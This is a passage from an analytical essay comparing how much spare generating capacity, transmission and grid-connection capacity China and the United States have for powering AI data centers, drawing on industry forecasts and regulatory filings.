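The record load of 1,551 GW in July 2026 leaves a reserve margin of about 6%, compared with 151% when we count nameplate capacity. Using the CEC's 92% availability for all thermal plants raises the margin to about 14%, and any contribution from wind would raise it further. China therefore has much less spare capacity at peak than its falling utilization hours suggest. In February the CEC expected tight summer supply in parts of the southwest, center and east, with imports from other provinces covering most of the gap.

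### Solar and batteries for a constant gigawatt

Developers sometimes propose to supply a data center with nothing but solar panels and batteries. A campus that draws a steady 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. Suppose the panels can carry it directly for nine hours and batteries have to cover the other fifteen. The batteries must deliver 15 GWh, and if they lose 15% of what goes in, the panels have to send them 17.6 GWh. The farm therefore has to produce 26.6 GWh a day:

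26.6 GWh ÷ (24 hours × 24%) = 4.6 GW of solar at the American capacity factor

26.6 GWh ÷ (24 hours × 12.4%) = 8.9 GW of solar at the Chinese one

The campus also needs 15 GWh of storage, or 3.75 GW of four-hour batteries, which is only enough for an average day. If December output is half the yearly average, the American solar farm has to double to 9.2 GW. If three cloudy days in a row then cut output to a quarter of the December norm, the batteries have to power the campus for four nights and most of three days, which takes about 67 GWh. That is nearly 17 GW of four-hour batteries, more than the 15 GW of batteries the whole United States added in 2025. A desert site with steady winter sun would need much less. Elsewhere, a gas plant or a grid connection for weeks with little sun would almost certainly be cheaper.

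On a grid, the batteries only have to supply the campus when the grid is short of power, not all night, because other plants supply it in ordinary hours. At PJM's current rating, 1.75 GW of four-hour batteries, holding 7 GWh, provides 1 GW of firm capacity. At the 2042/43 rating, the same firm capacity would take 5.3 GW of batteries. Providing it with solar alone takes about 14 GW.

Putting solar panels next to the batteries may not improve on this. PJM has no rating for the combination, and the utility Dominion Energy, in *Are ELCCs of renewable plus storage competitive with fossil fuel generation?*, doesn't expect it to do better than standalone batteries. Wang argues that solar, wind and storage can be worth more together than the sum of their separate credits. Dominion's view makes sense when other plants can recharge the batteries overnight, since the panels then add little. In a long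 cold spell with no spare power for charging, extra energy from any source becomes valuable, as Wang's argument suggests. But that is also when solar farms produce least, and PJM expects their credit to stay below 10% through 2042/43.

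## What is left after other demand

Part of each year's new capacity only meets growth in other demand. Data centers can use the power that new plants supply beyond that growth, plus any extra power that existing plants can produce.

### New plants and new demand

China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, 5% more than in 2024, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The increase was 494 TWh, or an average of 56 GW. Industry accounted for about 27 GW of that, services for 17 GW and households for 11 GW. Within services, electricity use for charging and swapping electric car batteries rose 48.8%.

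IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* reports that American demand rose 2.1% in 2025. With generation of about 4,430 TWh, that increase is roughly 91 TWh, or an average of 10.4 gigawatts.

Data centers caused some of this growth, so subtracting all of it would leave out power they already use. According to Energy Connects, BloombergNEF projects that data centers will account for 38% of the growth in US demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 6% in China. The table applies those shares to 2025.

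| Average GW | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Full-year output of plants added in 2025 | 114 | 12.6 |
| Growth in demand in 2025 | 56 | 10.4 |
| Growth without data centers | 53 | 6.4 |
| Left for data centers | 61 | 6.2 |

China's lead is again about ten to one, but both remainders are probably too high. If new Chinese wind and solar farms yield as little as they did in early 2026, the new plants supply only 78 GW and China's remainder falls to 25 GW. Chinese consumption grew another 5.3% in the first half of 2026 (Chu, 2026, *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity*). The increase was about 256 TWh, and additional wind and solar output covered 106 TWh of it. Other plants had to supply the rest, which helps explain why coal output rose.

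Power plant retirements reduce the remainder in the United States. At the usual capacity factor for coal, the 2 GW that owners closed in the first half of 2025 would remove about 1 average gigawatt. Closing all 8.7 GW they had planned for the year would have removed 4 average gigawatts and left only 2 for data centers. The IEA reports that federal policy has since helped slow coal retirements.

The same subtraction works for peak load. China's peak load set four records in the summer of 2026, the last on August 7, according to Xinhua's *China's peak power load hits another summer record* (2026). Mysteel's *NDRC* (2026) reports that the last peak was 1,557 GW, which is 49 GW above the 2025 record. Over the year to June, China added about 110 GW of coal, gas, hydro and similar plants that operators can call on when needed, according to NEA figures in People's Daily Online's *全国用电负荷三创历史新高* (2026).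 At PJM's 84% rating for coal, those plants provide 92 GW of firm capacity, about 43 GW more than the increase in peak load.

The gain depended on the weather. In April the NEA forecast a peak of 1,575 to 1,600 GW, according to *It is estimated that the maximum national electricity load in 2026* (2026), and in late July it still considered 1,600 GW possible if widespread heat persisted. A peak of 1,600 GW would have been a rise of 92 GW, enough to use up all the new firm capacity, much as the CEC had expected in February.

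American additions also roughly match the growth in peak load. Developers added between 7 and 17 GW of firm capacity in 2025. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada, then raised its forecast of combined summer peaks by just over 11 GW, according to a passage quoted by the power services company NAES. If developers completed 83% of what they planned for 2026, they would add about 22 GW of firm capacity. Closing 10 GW of old coal, gas and oil plants would remove about 8 GW of firm capacity. If the peak rose by another 11 GW, only about 3 GW would be left.

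### Has China always had twice the capacity it needs?

David Fishman, an electricity analyst at the consultancy Lantau Group in Shanghai, made the best-known claim about China's existing plants. He told Fortune that China's nationwide reserve margin had never dropped below 80 to 100%, while regional American grids typically run with 15%. Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, took this to mean that China has always had at least twice the capacity it needs, but an 80% margin is only 1.8 times the need.

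The table below tests the claim with capacity figures for June 2026 from Global Times and the August peak.

| What counts as capacity | GW | Margin over a 1,557 GW peak |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at nameplate | 4,040 | 159% |
| Without 1,270 GW of solar | 2,770 | 78% |
| Also without 680 GW of wind | 2,090 | 34% |
| After outages and low rivers, without storage | 1,578–1,704 | 1–9% |
| With pumped hydro and batteries | 1,672–1,798 | 7–15% |

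The last two rows update the earlier estimate of firm capacity, with thermal plants at 84% for the low figure and 92% for the high one. Both figures are based on an assumed total of about 450 GW of hydro in China, slightly more than it had at the end of 2025.

Fishman's claim holds as a minimum for nameplate capacity, since the current margin is far above 100%, but it is much too high as a measure of reliable supply. To reach a margin of 80 to 100% in August 2026, planners would have to count 37% to 53% of nameplate wind and solar capacity as reliable and assume that every other plant runs perfectly.

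The comparison with 15% also mixes two methods. American grids measure their margin as the gap between peak demand and the generation they expect to be available (Carrier Management, 2026). If they used nameplate capacity instead, the margin would be about 50% or more, because the United States had roughly a third of China's capacity at the end of 2024 and a summer peak of about 760 GW in 2025.

Another reason for caution is that China suffered a series of power shortages in 2021 and 2022 (Murtaugh, 2025, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*). If Fishman is right that the nameplate margin never fell below 80%, a margin of that size did not prevent the shortages.

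Supply held up better in 2026. By July 30, no province had needed to ration power or pay customers to cut their use, according to People's Daily Online. According to the same NEA briefing, coal, gas and hydro plants were running at full output wherever operators needed them. One would expect this with a margin of around 10%, whereas with a real margin of 100%, half the plants could have stayed off.

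### American margins

NERC reports margins by region because power cannot always move to where it is short. In its newest assessment, for the winter of 2026–27, NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions (Skinner 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). It considers the supply outlook better than a year earlier. Parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England could still run short if extreme weather coincides with limits on power lines or gas pipelines (Walton 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

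PJM expects to have 182.4 GW of operational capacity in winter, against a peak of about 147.5 GW and exports of 3.2 GW (PJM, 2026). That leaves 31.7 GW, a margin of 21%. But if plants failed at the rate of December 2022, when nearly a quarter of capacity broke down, PJM would lose about 44 GW and depend on imports and emergency measures. For example, grid operators can ask the Department of Energy for authority to order data centers and other large users onto their backup generators.

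The summer outlook was easier. Utility Dive reported in May that NERC counted 58 GW of additional summer capacity and expected demand to peak at about 865 GW. NERC found four areas at risk in extreme heat, down from six in 2025. The federal energy regulator FERC's *Summer Energy Market and Electric Reliability Assessment* (2026) names three of them as New England, western Texas and the Northwest. The fourth is in Saskatchewan, Canada.

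Solar probably explains much of the difference between the seasons. NERC's 58 GW includes 16.4 GW of solar and 14.7 GW of batteries, according to a post on Energy Central. American developers added about 27 GW of solar in 2025, so the 16.4 GW looks like an estimate of output at the summer peak, around 60% of nameplate. PJM rates solar at 7% of nameplate.

Older plants are also becoming less dependable. According to NERC figures in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026), coal and gas plants lost 58.9 TWh more potential generation to unavailability in 2025 than in 2024. That increase is an average of 6.7 gigawatts over the year, more than half of what the American plants added in 2025 can produce.

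Analysts disagree about how quickly the margins will shrink. NERC's long-term assessment forecasts that summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW over ten years, mostly because of data centers, and Utility Dive lists PJM, Texas and the Midwest among the regions at high risk. The consultancy Grid Strategies argues in *2025 LTRA Review* that NERC underestimates how much power regions can import and that data centers may need much less power than forecast. In *NERC 2026 SRA Review* (2026), Grid Strategies calculates that American resources exceed the expected peak by 45%, but this figure counts plants that are likely to connect but haven't yet, so it overstates what operators have today.

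The evidence on demand so far favors Grid Strategies. Several regions cut their 2026 forecasts because large customers were connecting more slowly than planned, according to NAES. EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) reports that peak load in Texas reached 91.1 GW in July 2026, only 6% above the 2023 record. The peak would have to quadruple in six years to match ERCOT's preliminary forecast of 368 GW for 2032.

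### Could China's idle coal plants supply data centers?

Fishman says that China could use idle coal plants if new wind and solar farms couldn't meet AI demand, though he calls this "not preferable." Over a whole year, the plants could generate much more than they do. Liao reports that the CEC expects coal to make up about 31% of China's 4,300 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2026, or roughly 1,330 GW. Each percentage point added to the coal fleet's capacity factor would increase its average output by about 13 GW. Raising the capacity factor from 47% to 56% would add about 120 GW on average, as much as Goldman Sachs expects all the world's data centers to need in 2030.

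Chinese operators already need most of these plants to meet peak demand in the hottest weeks of July and August. A coal plant with a capacity factor of 47% may run at full output on an August evening and at a third of that on an April afternoon, so it could generate more electricity over the year but has little spare firm capacity. The research firm Thunder Said Energy makes the same point in *Gas power* about the more than 400 GW of large American gas plants that run at an average capacity factor of 40%.

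The gap between a country's peak load and its average output roughly indicates how much more energy a fleet sized for the peak could produce. In 2025, China's peak was 1,508 GW and its average output was 1,210 GW, a gap of about 300 GW. The US peak was about 760 GW and its average output was 506 GW, a gap of about 250 GW. China generates more than twice as much electricity, but the two countries have similar spare capacity outside peak hours because Chinese demand is steadier. A data center campus in either country could use that capacity if it cut its load or ran its own generators during peak hours.

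The coal would cost little compared with the chips. If a plant burns 0.3 metric tons of standard coal per megawatt-hour, a typical rate for China, running a 1 GW campus for a year takes 2.6 million tons, or about 3.7 million tons of ordinary coal, which has less energy per ton. At an assumed 600 yuan per ton of ordinary coal, the fuel costs 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $310 million), less than 4% of the value the campus's hardware loses that year.

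A hundred such campuses would need about 370 million tons of coal a year, or about 9% of China's annual production at the July 2026 rate. China mined 340 million tons that month, 10.1% less than a year before, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Energy Production in July 2026* (2026). Power plants still had more than 30 days of coal in stock at the end of the month, so the lower output had not left them short. Chinese mines could probably supply the campuses.

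Emissions are a bigger obstacle. At about 0.82 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical value, one campus would emit 7.2 million tons a year. A hundred would emit 720 million, about 5% of the 13,900 million tons the IEA attributes to all the world's power plants. The IEA expects Chinese coal generation to decline slightly by 2030, and an expansion of this size would reverse that decline.

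*Powering China's data centres*, by Flowers and Thompson, describes coal as the round-the-clock supply for Chinese data centers, even as the country builds wind and solar farms at record speed.

### Goldman Sachs's 400 GW

In November 2025, the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that China would have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, which Murtaugh reports is triple what the world's data centers will need. According to Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape* (2025), this is an estimate of effective reserve, meaning reliable capacity above peak load, which the bank put at 25% of the peak. Goldman Sachs did not subtract the peak from nameplate capacity, which would already give about 2,500 GW.

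A grid's reserve can't all go to new customers, because some is needed for breakdowns and extreme weather. Goldman Sachs treats a reserve of 15% as the critical level for American grids. If China's 400 GW reserve is 25% of peak demand, the peak is 1,600 GW, and holding back 15% of that would take 240 GW. That would leave 160 GW for new demand, about 1.3 times the 120 GW that Goldman Sachs expects data centers worldwide to need.

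China's peak in 2030 will almost certainly be higher than 1,600 GW, since it already reached 1,557 GW in 2026. If the peak grows by 4.9% a year, the rate the IEA forecasts for electricity demand, it will be about 1,885 GW in 2030. A 400 GW reserve would then be 21% of the peak, about 117 GW more than a 15% reserve.

Even the 400 GW looks optimistic given the firm capacity estimated above. With a peak of 1,885 GW, China would need 2,285 GW of firm capacity to have 400 GW to spare, which is between 490 and 610 GW more than it has now. It would have to add more than 120 GW a year for four years, compared with the 100 GW or so that the CEC counted for 2026. Goldman Sachs may count more wind, hydro and battery capacity as firm, which would put China's starting point closer to the target.

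Goldman Sachs estimated that effective reserve in the United States fell from 26% to 19% in five years, and that eight of 13 regional grids were at or below the critical level. The national reserve of 19% is about 30 GW above that level. In January 2026 the bank's Samantha Dart said that almost all American grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030, according to Carrier Management. Goldman Sachs's forecasts therefore support a Chinese advantage, with perhaps 120 to 160 GW of usable reserve in China and little or none in the United States.

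### Morgan Stanley's 44 GW

Another investment bank, Morgan Stanley, forecast in November 2025 that American data centers would be 44 GW short of power through 2028. The bank started from 69 GW of new data center demand and subtracted 10 GW for projects already under construction and 15 GW for available grid connections, according to ugebrev.dk, a Danish site. The 44 GW is therefore demand from planned data centers that have no power lined up, not a nationwide shortage of power plants.

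Morgan Stanley has revised the estimate several times.

| Date of estimate | Period | New demand (GW) | Shortfall (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2025–2028 | 69 | 44 |
| December 2025 | 2025–2028 | not given | 47 |
| February 2026 | to 2028 | 74 | 49 |
| August 2026 | 2026–2028 | 68 | 38 |

*Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025) reports that the December revision followed higher forecasts of chip sales. The February figures come from Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026). The August estimate subtracts 15 GW for projects under construction and 15 GW for grid capacity, according to The Motley Fool's *Morgan Stanley Says AI Data Centers Face a 38-Gigawatt Power Gap* (2026). Part of the drop to 38 GW may come from the later starting year, so the drop doesn't prove that the shortage has eased.

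All four estimates leave out ways around the usual grid connection. In November, Morgan Stanley estimated that gas turbines could supply 15 to 20 GW, fuel cells 5 to 8 GW and deals with nuclear plants 5 to 15 GW, for a total of 25 to 43 GW (*Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*, 2025). The bank also expected some Bitcoin mines to convert to data centers, and it put the remaining shortfall at roughly 13 GW, or 19% of the 69 GW. The 44 GW that some people quote as the expected shortage is more than three times as large. The August estimate also excludes these options, as Lichtenberg (2026) makes clear in *Capital alone no longer clears a site*.

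Comparing China's 400 GW with America's 44 GW makes little sense, because the first is a national reserve at peak load and the second is demand from customers without a power supply. A country could have both a reserve and unmet demand if its spare capacity were far from the data centers or if connecting them took years.

### The share of growth that data centers cause

BloombergNEF attributes 38% of the growth in American electricity demand to data centers, but only 6% of the growth in Chinese demand. AI looks like a much heavier burden on the American grid by this measure mostly because other demand is growing more in China. If Chinese demand grows by 4.9% a year from 2025 to 2030 and American demand by 2%, as the IEA roughly forecasts, China will add about 2,800 TWh and the United States about 460 TWh. Data centers would then account for 168 TWh of the Chinese increase and 175 TWh of the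 American one, or about 20 GW of average power in each country.

Other forecasts for China range more widely. In *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues expect Chinese data centers to use 289 TWh in 2030, more than double their 2025 use. Flowers and Thompson expected 479 TWh. Even that would be less than 4% of China's electricity in 2030 if the total grows at the IEA's rate.

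The American figure is probably too low. The IEA attributes around half of the growth in American demand to data centers, which would be 26 average gigawatts by 2030. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) expects data center demand to rise by 35 GW in two years, from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. That forecast already assumes that developers finish only 50 to 60% of scheduled capacity on time. Developers would still have to open capacity much faster to meet it. They opened 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expected 11.5 GW over the remaining three quarters.

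The same forecasting error would be much harder for American utilities to absorb than for Chinese ones. If data centers in both countries grew by twice as much as BloombergNEF's shares imply, Chinese demand would rise by 5.2% a year instead of 4.9%, close to the growth its grid handled in 2025. American demand would rise by 2.7% a year instead of 2%, and utilities would need over a third more new supply than planned.

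## Moving power to the data center: transmission and grid connection

The reserves estimated so far are national totals, and a data center can use them only if power lines connect it to the plants with spare capacity. Suppose the western half of a country has 60 GW of firm capacity and a peak load of 50 GW, while the eastern half has 50 GW of capacity and a peak load of 55 GW. The country has 5 GW to spare. But if the lines between the two halves can carry only 3 GW, the east is 2 GW short at the peak while 7 GW in the west goes unused. If the lines could carry 5 GW, the west could cover the east's shortfall and still power a 5 GW campus of its own. Putting that campus in the east would require lines that carry 10 GW.

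Transmission lines have limits because current heats the wires, making them stretch and sag toward the ground. Operators also load lines below these limits in case one fails. If two identical lines can each carry 1 GW, the operator normally sends only about 1 GW over the pair, so that either could carry the whole flow alone. Adding up the ratings of a region's lines therefore overstates how much power they can deliver, much as adding up nameplate capacity does for power plants.

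Data centers make the problem worse by clustering. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, compared the projected 2030 electricity demand of six large American technology companies' data centers with each region's generating capacity. The ratio of demand to capacity was between 0.2 and 0.3 in Virginia and below 0.1 in Texas. The ratio excludes imported power, so Virginia's high figure is better read as a sign of how much the state will depend on transmission lines from its neighbors than as a forecast of blackouts.

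### China's lines from west to east

China's best wind and sun, and much of its coal, are in the north and west, while most of its factories and large cities are near the eastern coast, often 1,500 km or more away. Ding and colleagues report that in 2025, 998 TWh of electricity moved between China's regions and 2,124 TWh moved between its provinces, including the flows between regions. These flows averaged 114 GW and 242 GW over the year, or about 10% and 20% of the country's consumption. Inner Mongolia, Yunnan, Shanxi, Xinjiang and Sichuan each had net exports of more than 100 TWh.

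The flow between regions grew by 7.9%, or about 8 average gigawatts. Chinese demand grew by 56 average gigawatts in the same year, so most regions met most of their new demand with their own plants.

The longest transfers use ultra-high-voltage lines, which in China means direct current at 800 kilovolts (kV) or more and alternating current at 1,000 kV. High voltage matters because of how a line loses energy:

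current = power ÷ voltage

loss = current² × resistance

For the same power, doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the loss to a quarter. A 2,000 km direct-current line with one set of wires at +800 kV and the other at −800 kV has 1.6 million volts between the two sets. If the line's total resistance is 15 ohms, a realistic value, sending 8 GW takes 5,000 amps and wastes 375 MW, or 4.7%. At half the voltage, sending the same power would take 10,000 amps and waste 1,500 MW, or 19%.

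Direct current suits these distances because the grids at the two ends don't have to stay in step, as they would with alternating current. But each end needs an expensive converter station, so most of these lines run from one sending point to one receiving point, and a data center halfway along can't simply tap in.

A transmission line's rating, like a power plant's, is a maximum. The Ningxia–Hunan line, which opened in 2025, is rated at 8 GW and designed to deliver about 36 TWh a year, or 51% of what it could carry. About 9 GW of solar, 4 GW of wind and 4.6 GW of coal plants are meant to feed it. At China's average capacity factors, the solar and wind farms would produce about 18 TWh, half of the planned total, and coal would supply the rest. Without the coal plants, the line would average a quarter of its rating. The mix varies by line, and lines from the southwest carry mainly hydropower.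 According to the NEA, 22 ultra-high-voltage lines carried about 532 TWh in 2020, 46% of it renewable.

China's government wants to raise the capacity of west-to-east lines from about 340 GW in 2025 to more than 420 GW by 2030. If the extra 80 GW is used as heavily as planners expect the Ningxia–Hunan line to be, it will deliver an average of about 41 GW. That is less than one year's growth in Chinese electricity demand, but more than enough to supply the average of 20 GW that BloombergNEF's shares imply for new Chinese data centers by 2030.

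China is building transmission lines faster. According to Ding and colleagues, it opened 47,529 km of lines at 220 kV and above in 2025, 13,814 km more than in 2024. Spending on the grid rose 5.1% to 639.5 billion yuan (about $90 billion), and spending on direct-current projects rose 25.7%.

Who gets to use new transmission lines depends partly on provincial governments, which have long negotiated much of the power trade through annual contracts that fix volumes and prices in advance. An importing province may prefer to run its own coal plants, which provide local jobs and taxes. It may also have enough solar power of its own at noon, when western solar farms have the most to sell. An exporting province may want to keep its power during a shortage. When drought cut Sichuan's hydropower in August 2022, the province rationed electricity to factories while still sending some power east under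 contract. The central government wants a national power market largely in place by 2030, which would let trade between provinces respond more freely to prices.

### Moving the data centers instead

China's other option is to build data centers near the power plants and send data long distances instead of electricity. That is the purpose of the Eastern Data, Western Compute program, which dates from early 2022 and names eight hubs. The hubs in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou are meant to take computing work from the east, while the other four are near areas with many users, such as Beijing and the Yangtze River Delta.

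Saving on power lines is a weak reason for a company to build in the west. The Ningxia–Hunan line cost about 28 billion yuan, or roughly $500 million per gigawatt. That is about 2% of the cost of a 1 GW campus at Abilene's prices. The government has more to gain, because a campus that runs on surplus wind and solar power in the west uses no capacity on the lines to the coast.

Distance adds latency, or delay. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal takes at least 20 milliseconds to cover 2,000 km and return. Real routes are longer, and network equipment adds further delay. A person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice, but a program that has to exchange 50 messages in turn with a database that far away will lose at least a second. Online games and payment systems also have much tighter limits than chatbots. Distance from users hardly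 affects training if all the chips are at one site.

Moving large volumes of data also requires expensive fiber capacity. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 gigabits per second and more than nine days at 10 gigabits per second. Either time is tolerable for a training dataset that moves once, but a company that produces a petabyte of video every day would have to use the faster link almost constantly.

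These costs help explain why much of the demand has stayed in the east and why many western sites are little used. Ma thinks the smaller clusters in Guangdong and the Yangtze River Delta mainly serve companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, although both also have data centers in the west. Flowers and Thompson forecast that Chinese data centers would use 479 TWh in 2030, including 148 TWh in Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang, all in the east.

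American developers are making a similar choice without a national program. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes training campuses moving to states such as Louisiana and Mississippi, where they can get power sooner, while other data centers keep clustering in Virginia for its fiber networks and low latency. CSIS expects Virginia and Texas together to have 34% of American data center capacity in 2030.

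### How little high-voltage line the United States builds

American companies completed 888 miles of new transmission lines at 345 kV and above in 2024, compared with nearly 4,000 miles in 2013, according to the advocacy group Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025). The group first reported 322 miles for 2024 and corrected the number after FERC revised its data.

China opened about 21,000 miles of transmission lines in 2024, 24 times as many as the United States. That ratio overstates the difference, because the Chinese count starts at 220 kV and so includes many regional lines that the American count leaves out.

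The American total of 888 miles is also often compared with a need for at least 5,000 miles a year. pv magazine USA's *Transmission build last year was at one fifth the pace needed* (2025) traces this benchmark to a Department of Energy study of the cheapest future power system, which would rely heavily on renewables. A country that met its data center demand with gas plants built nearby would need fewer long lines. The American total also excludes existing lines that utilities refitted with better wires.

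Lines between regions are particularly hard to build because no single company is responsible for them. The Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) found that established utilities built 98% of American transmission lines, by length, between 2016 and 2024. These utilities build within the areas they already serve. Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026) argues that new lines can often pay for themselves through cheaper power, less curtailment and fewer outages. But the savings may go to customers in one state while customers in another live with the towers and pay part of the bill.

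### Connecting a power plant

A new American power plant also needs permission to join the grid. The magazine essay Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes a process that is broadly the same in every major region:

1. The developer applies to the grid operator. Many operators now ask for a larger deposit than they used to, along with proof that the developer has land.
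2. The operator models the grid at peak demand with the new plant included. This system impact study identifies overloaded equipment and estimates the cost of upgrades.
3. If the developer accepts that cost, the operator works out the physical connection and gives a second estimate.
4. The developer signs an interconnection agreement.
5. The utility builds the upgrades, and the plant can start.

Developers can withdraw after each cost estimate, and most eventually do. Almost 40% of withdrawals from 2020 to 2023 came after the system impact study. A withdrawal can change the estimates for projects behind it in the queue, because their studies assumed it would pay for certain upgrades. In one extreme case, a new study raised the bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had opened. Operators now study projects in groups, which spreads the cost of shared upgrades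 and makes each withdrawal less disruptive.

For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from application to agreement was 34 months. The median wait from application to opening rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress, and reached 60 months in 2025, according to the industry group Advanced Energy United (2026). A plant that opened in 2025 after a 60-month wait applied in 2020, so the 2025 figure is still weak evidence about recent reforms.

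Withdrawals provide an earlier, encouraging sign. Projects that dropped out in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 40 months in 2024, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data reported by the American Public Power Association. Most of that capacity would probably never have been built, so the withdrawals mainly save engineers' time.

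Works in Progress reports that developers have withdrawn 72% of all grid connection requests made since 2000. At most 28% can have led to a working plant, and the true share is lower because some requests are still waiting. The share is lower still by capacity, as Berkeley Lab found that about 14% of the capacity requested from 2000 to 2018 was operating by the end of 2023.

PJM's first group under its new rules shrank from 306 projects in the first phase to 130 in the third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The system impact studies for the three phases took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or about 15 months in total. FERC has approved a faster route for plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years, but PJM will consider no more than ten a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track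 review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*).

Completing the grid-connection studies doesn't guarantee that a project will be built. At the end of 2024, more than 240 GW of American solar projects, some with batteries, had a draft or signed interconnection agreement, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), cited in pv magazine USA's *ERCOT outperformed on interconnection in 2024 likely due to connect and manage* (2026). Building them all would take about nine years at the 2025 rate. Many of these projects must have been waiting for something else, such as permits, equipment, buyers or the grid upgrades.

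Texas connects plants faster than other regions, largely because of a policy called connect and manage. A plant can start before the utility has finished every grid upgrade, and ERCOT cuts its output when lines are full. Other operators offer a similar option, but outside Texas developers choose the slower, firm service for 87% of the capacity they propose, according to Works in Progress. They do so because they would otherwise lose the payments for firm capacity. Connect and manage therefore adds energy sooner than it adds supply that planners can rely on at peak.

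### Connecting a data center

Large customers usually go through a separate process that starts with the local utility. The utility checks whether its lines and substations can supply the site, agrees on who pays for new equipment, and builds it. PJM has no queue of its own for large loads. Utilities send PJM the demand they expect, and PJM decides how much to include in its forecast (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). For the 2027 forecast, near-term demand has to be backed by a firm commitment, such as a service contract. Utilities also had to ask customers whether they had made the same request elsewhere.

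In Texas, Works in Progress counted 143.5 GW of data centers seeking a grid connection in October 2025. ERCOT's spring 2026 figures imply about 400 GW. Nobody could have planned enough real campuses in half a year to account for that increase, and utilities that treat every request as a real project may build substations that no one uses.

Equipment can still delay a serious customer. In mid-2025, according to Flowers and Thompson, transformers took an average of 143 weeks to be delivered in the United States, while Chinese-made ones took 48 weeks in China, about 22 months less. Transformers change the voltage between the grid and a substation or data center, so a campus can't draw much grid power without them. A buyer can shorten the delay by ordering before the studies are finished, but risks paying for a transformer that doesn't suit the final design. Large utilities and technology companies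 can take that risk more easily than small developers can.

Flowers and Thompson also found that an onshore wind farm takes two years to develop in China and five in the United States, and that large solar farms take half as long to build in China as in the United States. Data centers in China therefore wait less time for both new power supply and the equipment to connect it.

### Where the federal rules stand

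In the United States, the federal government regulates transmission between states, while states regulate sales to final customers. A 1 GW campus complicates this division because it is a retail customer that can affect power flows across several states. In October 2025, the Department of Energy proposed that FERC regulate how large loads connect to the transmission system.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend their rules for large loads or change them. It asked about faster studies, fair sharing of costs, data centers with their own power plants, new services for flexible customers, and joint studies of data centers and nearby plants. FERC did not set common rules. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not change any operator's tariff, the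 document that sets its terms and charges. Operators can propose their own definition of a large load, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

FERC has also limited what operators can impose. In October, it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large loads that lacked matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC found the plan intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

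All six operators filed new proposals between November 13 and 19. PJM's is the most ambitious. It would study power plants and large loads together and finish the studies in one year instead of two, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Customers could also take a limited service while the utility builds upgrades. PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, which would be mid-March 2027. The old tariffs apply until FERC rules. The shorter timeline covers only the studies, so a campus that needs a new line or transformer will still have to wait for it to be built.

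Details of the other filings come mainly from Gayed (2026), *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investor newsletter that also promotes shares in a turbine maker. By this account, PJM's flexible customers would have to cut their use within five minutes of an order. One failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. MISO proposed a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000. The fee is trivial for a company building a $26 billion campus, but a speculator who applies in twenty places would pay $5 million.

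Four grid operators would cut off customers without firm service when power reached a set price: $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP (which covers much of the Great Plains), $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. Idle hardware costs a campus nearly $1,000 per megawatt-hour, so it would pay far more than any of these prices to keep running. The $25 trigger looks especially severe, since power often costs more than that in ordinary hours. A campus on those terms would probably need substantial backup supply or would treat the service as a stopgap.

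ERCOT is largely outside these rules because its grid is almost entirely within Texas. The state sets the terms there, including the reliability requirements in Senate Bill 6.

### Does America already have enough electricity?

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers and that the problem is getting it to them. In Texas, for example, 42% of capacity went unused half of the time in 2024. Grid operators let projects into the connection queue in order of arrival and charge little for a place, so developers submit speculative requests that hold up better ones. In PJM, the cost of securing firm capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. The essay estimates that connecting just 30% of the renewable projects stuck in the queue for five years or more would have reduced that cost by 63%.

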